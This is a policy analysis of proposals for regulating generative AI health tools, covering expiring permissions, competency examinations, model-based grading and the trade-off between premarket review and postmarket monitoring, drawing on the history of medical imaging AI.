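American developers need no permission to release a general chat assistant, so there is no approval that could expire. A rule could start by requiring permission for particular uses, such as interpreting X-rays for patients. Permission might last 12 months and be renewable if an independent review of randomly chosen answers found a harmful error rate below a set limit. *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) describes a related proposal by Bakul Patel of Google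 and David Blumenthal of Harvard. Clinical AI would pass examinations, work under expert supervision, and undergo retraining and recertification, possibly under a national board that could withdraw its certificate. Google develops such models, so it has an interest in the rules, although a board with that power would not obviously favor it.

The Paragon Health Institute suggests retesting some devices at short intervals at first, then at longer ones if their results stay stable. This would save money and focus testing where it is most useful, since recalls of AI devices seem to be most common soon after clearance. For a general-purpose model, the schedule should restart whenever the developer makes a major change.

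Regulators may not be willing to let permission lapse, however. The EU's 2017 device law gave products with older certificates until May 2024 to obtain new ones. Reviewers fell so far behind that hospitals might have run short of devices, so in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device. Switching off an assistant that hundreds of millions of people use would be even harder. This is another reason to attach permission to single uses. An assistant that lost its permission to interpret X-rays could still draft leases, so a regulator could plausibly let that permission lapse.

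### Examining competence

Clinicians get a license by showing that they have the necessary knowledge and judgment, and the public then trusts them to handle cases they weren't tested on. The FDA is considering a similar approach for generative devices, because their range of inputs and outputs may be too large to test fully.

The examination Innolitics describes would have up to ten parts, depending on the product's use and risk. Examiners would check whether the software recognizes an emergency, and would count sending everyone to the hospital as a failure, as well as sending too few people. They would try to persuade it to perform tasks outside its purpose, reword and repeat questions, and compare results across dialects and levels of literacy. An agent would have to recognize when one of its tools had failed and stop for human approval before doing anything irreversible. The pass mark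 might be the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of "a median clinician in practice", a phrase quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*.

In medical imaging, success at one task can be a poor predictor of success at another. In the ABRA tests, agents that marked supplied findings almost perfectly could hardly locate any themselves. A person who can write up a scan can probably also read one to some extent, but an examiner can't assume that a model's skills are linked in this way. Passing one part of an examination is therefore weaker evidence of ability in the rest of the work for a model than for a person.

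Matching the median clinician is also probably not enough for a single model that serves millions of people, unless there is evidence that its errors don't fall mainly on one group. Suppose a thousand doctors and one model each miss 5 percent of cases. The doctors' misses will be partly scattered, so a patient can often get a correct second opinion. But the model may miss the same kind of case everywhere, so a patient who asks it again at another hospital would get the same wrong answer.

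The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to testing for general "competency" and wants tests of the specific tasks a device will perform, under defined conditions of use. The imaging record supports this position, since models built and tested for a particular job have usually done better than general ones. But nobody can list every task a chat assistant will be used for. Examiners could instead draw cases from what people actually ask it, including more of the questions where a wrong answer would do the most harm. To do this, they would need access to the developer's logs.

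Grading so many open-ended answers is expensive. The FDA paper allows for using another language model as the grader if it meets the same standards of independence as a human expert. Innolitics, which has long argued for this, suggests having people grade about 1,000 reports and training a model on their judgments to grade the rest. This could make frequent testing affordable. But if the grader and the model being tested learned the same mistakes from similar data, the grader would mark those mistakes as correct. The same thing can happen when a hospital scores its software against reports that radiologists wrote with the software's help. People should therefore keep grading a random share of the answers.

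Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. In the United States, the states license doctors, while the FDA regulates products.

### Less certainty before sale in exchange for monitoring

The most consequential question in the FDA paper is whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device's benefits and risks and rely more on monitoring after it is sold. Monitoring could consist of repeating the original tests, having independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for drift.

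There is a serious case for lighter rules before sale. Innolitics argues that a study before sale covers one version and one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. It says monitoring after sale finds failures that nobody could have predicted. Innolitics sells regulatory services to such companies, but much of its argument is true of imaging AI. Accuracy often changed at new hospitals, and developers may have replaced a product by the time a trial of it ends. Delaying a useful product can also harm patients. In Stockholm, Aidoc's detector flagged most of the bleeds that the first radiologist overlooked.

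The Paragon Health Institute, which favors market-oriented health policy, makes a more limited case for monitoring. It considers the current premarket review necessary but not sufficient, and opposes adding a more extensive review that would duplicate it. Instead, it would monitor only devices that could do significant harm and are "unpredictable", meaning they can give different outputs for identical inputs. Some would periodically be retested with their original tests. For others, hospitals would pool error data in a shared registry without exchanging individual patients' records. Paragon worries that costly monitoring would discourage adoption and favor rich hospitals over poor ones.

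A shared registry is a good idea, because few hospitals see enough cases to detect a modest decline on their own. But Paragon's definition of unpredictability would leave out much of what went wrong in imaging, because a fixed program that misses the same bleed every time is predictable. The two weaker detectors in Stockholm could miss more than a third of bleeds and still fall outside the scheme. Repeating the original test on an unchanged model would give the original result, however badly the model does on a new hospital's patients. Repeating a test is much more useful for a chat assistant, because its developer may have changed it since the last test.

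The larger problem with the exchange is that a company would get the lighter review at once, while the public would have to wait for the monitoring. In imaging, that monitoring mostly never happened. Nine years passed between the approval of ImageChecker and the first large study of such software in ordinary practice, and ECRI has only recently announced its contract to monitor AI devices for the FDA. The record therefore shows that tests before sale are weaker than they look, but it doesn't support replacing them with monitoring that doesn't yet exist.

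Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, a commentary from a device law practice, recalls that earlier FDA guidance also allowed data collected after sale to fill some gaps in the evidence, but says the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice. In April 2026 the FDA refused Harrison.ai's request to replace some reviews with monitoring. That petition would have removed the application for later products, whereas under the discussion paper the FDA would still require an application but accept more uncertainty when deciding on it. Lenz also thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal authority. Without it, the FDA could grant the lighter review and then be unable to enforce the monitoring.

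General-purpose models could make the exchange work better than it would in imaging, but only if monitoring is fast. Suppose tests before release suggest that an assistant gives harmful answers to 0.05 percent of health questions, and the true rate is 0.5 percent. At 10 million questions a week, the assistant would give 45,000 more harmful answers a week than the tests suggested. Doctors who graded 2,000 random answers would expect one harmful answer and find about ten, so they could raise the alarm in the first week. If nobody checked for a year, there would be more than 2 million extra harmful answers. A sensible exchange would therefore require the review to start on the day of release, set the error rate at which the product must stop, and end the permission automatically if the results don't arrive. It should not apply to rare catastrophic harms, because even the first failure may be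 a catastrophe.

RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 comments on the discussion paper, with widely varying advice. In its letter of October 19, the Chamber supports evidence and monitoring in proportion to risk, but asks the FDA not to presume that software for patients is riskier than software for professionals. The Chamber argues that a tool which gives a patient points to discuss at a future appointment is much less dangerous than one that recommends an immediate change of medication. That is right, but a patient is usually less able than a doctor to notice when either tool is wrong.

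Industry and hospitals had already disagreed about how to update the system. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, thought the FDA's existing premarket and postmarket powers were enough for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted new pathways. MedTech Dive reported that AdvaMed, in reply to the FDA's 2025 request about measuring performance in use, opposed "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" for monitoring. The American Hospital Association asked the agency to focus on higher-risk devices, according to 24x7, a trade magazine.

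The Consumer Technology Association told the FDA that there are few established protocols for who should monitor generative tools in healthcare after deployment, or how. Until the agency can say who will do this monitoring and who will pay for it, it has little to offer patients in return for accepting more uncertainty before the tools are sold.
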